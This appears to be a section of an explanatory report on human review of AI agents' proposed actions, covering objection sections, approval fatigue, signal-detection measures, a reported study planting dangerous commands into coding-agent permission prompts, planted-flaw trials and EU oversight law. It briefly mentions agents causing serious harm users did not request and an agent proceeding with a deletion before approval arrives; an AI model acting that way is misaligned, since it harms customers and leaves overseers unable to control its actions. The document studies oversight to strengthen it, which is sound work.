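Mitchell and colleagues dispute some people's expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas authorising an agent's actions requires them to keep track of a whole plan. They recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotating the job, and reviewing related actions together. They also suggest having software check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a backup exists. These measures are easy enough to try before anyone knows how fast skills fade.

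### What the objections cost to read

An objections section could itself cause fatigue. The time it adds each day is:

added time = proposals × (words ÷ reading speed + time spent checking)

If we assume that a section has 150 words and the manager reads 200 words a minute, reading it takes 45 seconds. The closest measurement of checking time is from the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants took a little under four minutes on average to judge an answer. The table uses 225 seconds for checking.

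| | 5 proposals a day | 100 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading every section** | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| **Checking every objection** | 18 minutes 45 seconds | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| **Total** | 22 minutes 30 seconds | 7 hours 30 minutes |

The manager has time to check every objection if she gets five proposals a day, but with 100, reading and checking the objections would fill her working day before she had read any of the plans. If the agent cut each section of objections to 50 words, she would save 50 minutes of reading but still have more than six hours of checking, so she would have to leave most objections unchecked.

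### When to require an objections section

A company could require the section in every proposal, only in proposals for irreversible or costly plans, or only when a separate check finds a serious objection. It could also combine the last two rules.

To compare them, suppose 10 of the 100 daily plans are irreversible or costly. Four of the 100 have a serious flaw, including two of those 10. The separate check catches half of the flawed plans and wrongly flags one in ten of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, but the models' scores on real coding sessions give little reason to expect a much better check.

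| When the section is required | Sections a day | Time to read and check them | Flawed plans that get a section |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 100 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| **Irreversible or costly plans** | 10 | 45 minutes | 2 of 4, including both costly ones |
| **A separate check finds a serious objection** | 12 | 54 minutes | 2 of 4, probably including one costly one |
| **Either of these** | 20 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 of 4, including both costly ones |

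Always requiring the section looks best in the last column, but only if the manager keeps reading it. It also makes the section's presence uninformative, like an objection from an analyst who has to oppose every merge. Under the separate check, 2 of the 12 plans with a section are flawed (17 per cent), compared with 4 per cent of all plans, so she would have a reason to slow down as soon as she saw a section. But she might take the absence of a section as clearance, even though the check misses half of the flawed plans.

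A rule that people review plans that are hard to reverse is predictable and focuses the reviewer's time where mistakes do most harm. But the agent shouldn't decide which plans qualify, because an agent that wrongly believes there is a backup will believe it can undo a deletion. The company could decide by type of action instead. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separating read-only inspection and reversible local edits from payments, messages to outsiders and changes that are hard to undo. It would group low-risk actions and have the agent pause before the first consequential change.

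Requiring the section every time is reasonable for someone who approves five plans a day. For someone who approves 100, the combined rule is better, and the company should ask whether the other 80 plans need individual approval.

For a plan like the merge, the agent could also do a trial run, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests for consequential or loosely specified tasks. The manager would see which records the agent was about to delete. She might be more alarmed by seeing two people with different first names on the same line than by reading a paragraph about matching rules.

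When a section does appear, it should be easy to answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a message asking for a human decision name what is at stake, list the options, give a recommendation, explain why the system can't decide, and ask a question that takes one line to answer. For the merge, that might be:

> This plan would permanently delete 9,000 customer records. Some may belong to different people who share an address, and the files don't show which. I recommend flagging the records for staff instead of deleting them. Do you want me to delete any record before someone has checked it?

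The agent also has to wait for the reply. If it continues the merge in the meantime, the manager's "no" could arrive after the records are gone.

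## Testing whether approval depends on the plan

To find out whether an objections section changes what its managers approve, a company has to give them some plans it knows are sound and some it knows are flawed, and compare their decisions. It could put a clear objections section in every risky proposal and make the agent wait for an answer without learning this.

### Telling plans apart and being cautious

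Nobody can observe counterfactual sensitivity in a single decision, because it depends on what the manager would have done with a worse plan. But a company can estimate it from many decisions:

counterfactual sensitivity = approval rate for sound plans − approval rate for flawed plans

If managers approve 90 per cent of sound merges and 30 per cent of merges that would delete real customers, their counterfactual sensitivity is the difference, 60 percentage points. A perfect reviewer scores 100, while a manager who approves everything, refuses everything or decides by coin toss scores zero.

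This measure can rise when managers become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling plans apart. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates caution from the ability to tell plans apart. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies its terms to airport screeners, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI.

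Suppose that every plan gives the manager some amount of doubt. Flawed plans give her more on average, but a sound plan sometimes worries her more than a flawed one. She refuses a plan when her doubt passes a certain threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between her average doubt about flawed plans and her average doubt about sound ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of flawed plans refused) − z(share of sound plans refused)

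The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the manager can't tell the two kinds of plan apart. Here are three invented managers:

| | Sound plans refused | Flawed plans refused | Counterfactual sensitivity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusting manager** | 2% | 15% | 13 points | 1.0 |
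| **Wary manager** | 31% | 69% | 38 points | 1.0 |
| **Discerning manager** | 2% | 50% | 48 points | 2.1 |

The trusting and wary managers are equally good at telling flawed plans from sound ones, but the wary one refuses at a lower level of doubt. An objections section that made the trusting manager as wary would almost triple her counterfactual sensitivity. The company might welcome that if bad merges did serious harm, but she would also refuse 29 more of every 100 sound plans. The discerning manager has a higher d′, so she stops half of the flawed plans while refusing no more sound ones than the trusting manager does.

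An objections section could raise d′ by making a fault easier to notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that successful monitoring requires noticing the relevant cues, which a badly designed interface or too little time can prevent.

In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, d′ was about 0.3 for people who saw a recommendation with its evidence and 0.6 for people who saw the evidence about every price. This calculation is rough because participants chose among three prices instead of approving or refusing one. But it suggests that the second format did more than make people cautious.

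### What an approval rate can hide

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, in which the agent asks whether it may take a particular action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts reflexively and look harder at plans.

That may well be true, but we can't tell from the rates alone. The table shows four invented reviewers, each making 1,000 decisions. Two match the rate for prompts and two match the rate for plans.

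| | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Overall approval | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect review of prompts** | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% | 100 points |
| **Random review of prompts** | 1 of 30 | 29 of 970 | 97% | about 0 |
| **Perfect review of plans** | 390 of 390 | 0 of 610 | 61% | 100 points |
| **Random review of plans** | 152 of 390 | 238 of 610 | 61% | 0 |

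An approval rate of 97 per cent is right if 3 per cent of the commands are dangerous and users stop all of them. A rejection rate of 39 per cent shows that people aren't approving every plan automatically, but they could be rejecting sound plans as often as flawed ones. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something they wanted.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar point about research on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Someone who always agrees with a very accurate system will usually be right but may be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. Of the 22 studies they found that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, 20 used novices. We may therefore learn little about a manager who has handled customer data for years, even from the better measurements.

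### A dangerous command during a coding session

Anthropic also tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

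Only 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce a fall like that. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall is a difference between testers rather than a change in the same people as they tired. Unless the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, the testers who saw it after answering 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

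The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe ones, so nobody can calculate their counterfactual sensitivity or d′. If they refused 3 per cent of safe prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6 per cent of safe prompts, it would be zero.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would run in auto mode, where an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The company's interest in the result is a good reason for somebody independent to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

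The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of her work. To see what happens in real use, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had not been randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

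Most importantly, nobody inserted a flawed plan into the sessions. People might catch more flaws in plans than in commands, because they expect to read a plan, whereas a command is a line or two that interrupts other work. They might also catch fewer, because danger can be easier to see in a single command than in a plan that looks sensible. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and a merge of live customer databases would probably count.

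### Fictional bombs and deliberate errors

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots the threat, the software tells them it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one airport caught 88 per cent of these threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

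The contrast with 13.6 per cent is encouraging. It suggests that people can reliably catch planted threats when looking for them is their job and they get regular training and feedback. The coding testers were trying to do another task. A manager approving a merge is probably somewhere in between, since reviewing plans is part of her job but she rarely learns which faults she missed.

Airports measure screeners by their hit rate, the share of fictional threats they catch. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100 per cent. The airport would soon notice the long queues, but a company might not notice that its managers had begun to refuse sound plans, so it also has to count those refusals.

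Reviewing a plan resembles reviewing a research paper, because the reviewer has to follow an argument to find the fault. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to groups to test whether training helped them find errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper they received, 2.71 errors in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training packages had only a slight effect.

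In an earlier experiment at the same journal, researchers put eight errors into a paper it was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none.

The later experiment also shows why a company should record both what a manager notices and what she decides. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't. Reviewers who noticed the fault were therefore more likely to reject the paper, but some must have rejected it without noticing the fault. A manager could likewise refuse the merge because of the timetable. Her refusal would then protect the customers only until the agent moved the start to an earlier hour.

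### A trial for the merge

To test an objections section, the company could give each manager one test merge proposal among her ordinary ones. Half of these test proposals would use a sound matching rule that compares names and addresses. The other half would use a rule that compares only addresses, and so would treat members of the same household as one person. Every test proposal would describe its rule in one plain sentence and link to the matched pairs, so that an attentive manager could find the fault without help.

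The company would then randomly give each proposal a real objection, an irrelevant one or none, which makes six versions. The real objection would read:

> The matching rule may treat different people at one address as the same person. The attached list shows matched pairs with different dates of birth.

The irrelevant one would be about as long and look equally serious:

> The merge may run past six in the morning and delay the first orders. The attached list shows how long earlier merges took.

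The real objection uses the same words for both rules, but the attached list has three pairs for the sound rule and 412 for the flawed one. A manager can tell the plans apart only by opening the list. If she approves a flawed plan, the software holds the merge and tells her why. The company counts an edit to the plan as a refusal only if it removes the fault, and it asks her the reason for each refusal.

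Lumbroso (2026) defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content" in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. He proposes testing an AI agent's recorded reasons by pairing a relevant change with an irrelevant one, much as Rastogi did. The same pairing works for people. The irrelevant objection shows what happens when the section is present but contains nothing useful.

The table lists five possible results of the trial. Each cell gives the approval rate for sound plans, followed by the rate for flawed ones.

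| What managers do | No objection | Irrelevant objection | Real objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the objection and open the list** | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 90% / 60% |
| **Read the objection but don't open the list** | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 70% / 60% |
| **Become cautious at any objection** | 90% / 80% | 70% / 60% | 70% / 60% |
| **Take any objection as a sign of careful work** | 90% / 80% | 95% / 90% | 95% / 90% |
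| **Skip the section** | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% |

The section is a ritual if managers respond the same way to a real objection and an irrelevant one, as they do in the last three rows. A ritual can still change how many plans they approve. When any objection makes managers cautious, they stop twice as many flawed merges as before. A company that tested only flawed merges, with and without a section, would call that a success.

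The trial needs sound plans for a similar reason. After a real objection, managers who open the list and managers who only read the paragraph both approve 60 per cent of flawed merges. But those who only read the paragraph also refuse 30 per cent of the sound ones, so their counterfactual sensitivity stays at 10 points, while it rises to 30 for those who open the list.

### How many reviews it takes

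Suppose that managers detect 20 per cent of flawed merges with an irrelevant objection and 40 per cent with a real one. Here detection means refusing the plan or removing its fault. The number of reviews needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference that does. For 20 and 40 per cent:

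n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.5

The company therefore needs 79 reviews in each group. With three kinds of objections section, that means 237 reviews of flawed plans, and another 237 if it wants as many reviews of sound ones. Two other comparisons need more:

| What the company wants to detect | Reviews in each group |
|---|---|
| **Detection of flawed plans rises from 20% to 40%** | 79 |
| **Counterfactual sensitivity rises from 10 to 30 points** | 114 |
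| **Refusal of sound plans rises from 10% to 15%** | 683 |

Measuring counterfactual sensitivity takes more reviews because it combines two approval rates, each with its own uncertainty. The last row implies a more serious problem: a trial with 79 reviews in each group could easily show that an objections section catches twice as many flawed merges but miss that it also makes managers refuse 50% more sound ones. A company that mostly receives sound plans could then adopt a section that does more harm than good.

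A small trial can't prove that the section is useless either. If managers caught 20 per cent of flawed merges in both groups of 79, the true difference could still be as large as 12 percentage points. To show that the section is useless, the company would have to decide the largest benefit it would ignore, then run a trial big enough to rule out anything larger.

Few companies have hundreds of managers who approve merges. If each manager reviewed several flawed plans, the company would need fewer people but more reviews, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The number of reviews grows by this factor:

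1 + (plans per manager − 1) × correlation between one manager's decisions

If each manager reviews four flawed plans and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The company would need 126 reviews in each group, which 32 managers could provide. Each plan would need a different fault, because a manager who had just missed the shared addresses and heard about it would look for them next time.

The faults would also have to be equally hard to find in every group. Riz à Porta and colleagues measure the difficulty of a fictional threat as the proportion of its appearances that screeners missed. A company could do the same in a pilot. If managers overlooked a missing backup 10 per cent of the time and the shared addresses 80 per cent of the time, the company should give every group the same mixture of the two.

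### When people recognise the test

A planted flaw is a fair test only if it looks like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with fictional threats. The screeners judged that 34 per cent of such images contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot artefacts could have an excellent hit rate on fictional threats and still miss a real bomb.

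Reviewers could also recognize a planted merge, for instance if an employee wrote it in a style the agent never uses. The company would do better to reuse flawed plans that the agent wrote and somebody caught. These would be realistic, though they would leave out the kinds of fault that everybody has missed so far. The company could also ask people outside the trial to guess which proposals were planted, and rewrite the planted ones if the guesses were much better than chance.

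Even a realistic test can change what it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, and only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, or a short block in which half did, and gave feedback on them, students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

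Later experiments suggested that the added displays helped by making Ts seem more common, not through the feedback alone. The benefit depended on how closely the planted target matched the real one. Students who mostly saw planted Ts got less help finding an O.

So the company's managers will probably be more alert during the trial than afterwards, and the trial will overstate how well they normally review. The company could keep them alert by planting flaws indefinitely, as airports do. But if every planted flaw is a missing backup, managers may get better at noticing missing backups and no better at noticing households.

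Planting flawed plans permanently would also take a lot of time. In the version of the experiment that scattered the added displays through the session, those displays raised the share containing a T from 10 to 25 per cent. If 4 of every 100 merge plans were flawed, the company would have to add 28 flawed ones to reach 25 per cent, and managers would have to read them all. Fewer might be enough, but we can't work out how many from a letter-search experiment.

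The trial also deceives staff, at least about which proposals are real. The company can reduce the deception by telling managers in advance that some proposals over the coming year will contain planted faults. This warning need not ruin the test. In the BMJ experiment with eight errors, reviewers who knew they were in a study did not perform significantly differently from those who didn't. But knowing about a study is different from expecting planted errors, so the company should still assume that a warning will make people somewhat more careful.

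The organization should also tell managers soon after each test that the flaw was planted, and use the results to improve the objections section instead of ranking individuals. A manager who fears for her job could refuse every plan that has a serious-sounding objection. Another might find a real fault, assume it is a drill and approve the plan because she expects the software to stop it. Managers should therefore report every fault in the same way, and nobody should tell them that a flaw was planted until they have decided.

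### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (suppliers of high-risk AI systems) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers (organisations that use the systems) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

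A company could use a checklist or a test to show that it complies with human oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of checklist items, such as whether somebody has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick both for a manager who has never stopped a bad plan. A test, such as a planted-flaw trial, measures whether overseers notice wrong outputs and override them. Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are expensive, need expert staff and may not carry over from one workplace to another. They suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt.

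In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. Experts might instead look at the conditions of the work, for example by using time stamps to check whether an overseer decided too quickly to have paid attention. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing people in the actual oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

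They also note that the Act names overreliance but not underreliance. Providers may therefore have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to reject too much. A company that measured only how many flawed plans its managers stopped would also miss this error. Measuring d′ would reveal it, because d′ also accounts for the sound plans they rejected.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions state that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

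Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on an automated result, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. They argue that a company could therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If its reviewers approved sound and flawed recommendations equally often, the company would struggle to claim that they were really deciding. Neither law sets a minimum detection rate, so a good trial result would be evidence of meaningful review but would not guarantee compliance.

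The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

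The oversight rules in Article 14 probably don't cover an agent that merges customer databases, because that isn't a listed high-risk use. Article 22 of the GDPR would matter only if losing an account affected the customer seriously enough. Article 14 would cover an agent that proposes which job applicants to reject, and an employer that uses one has until December 2027 to find out whether its reviewers catch bad proposals.
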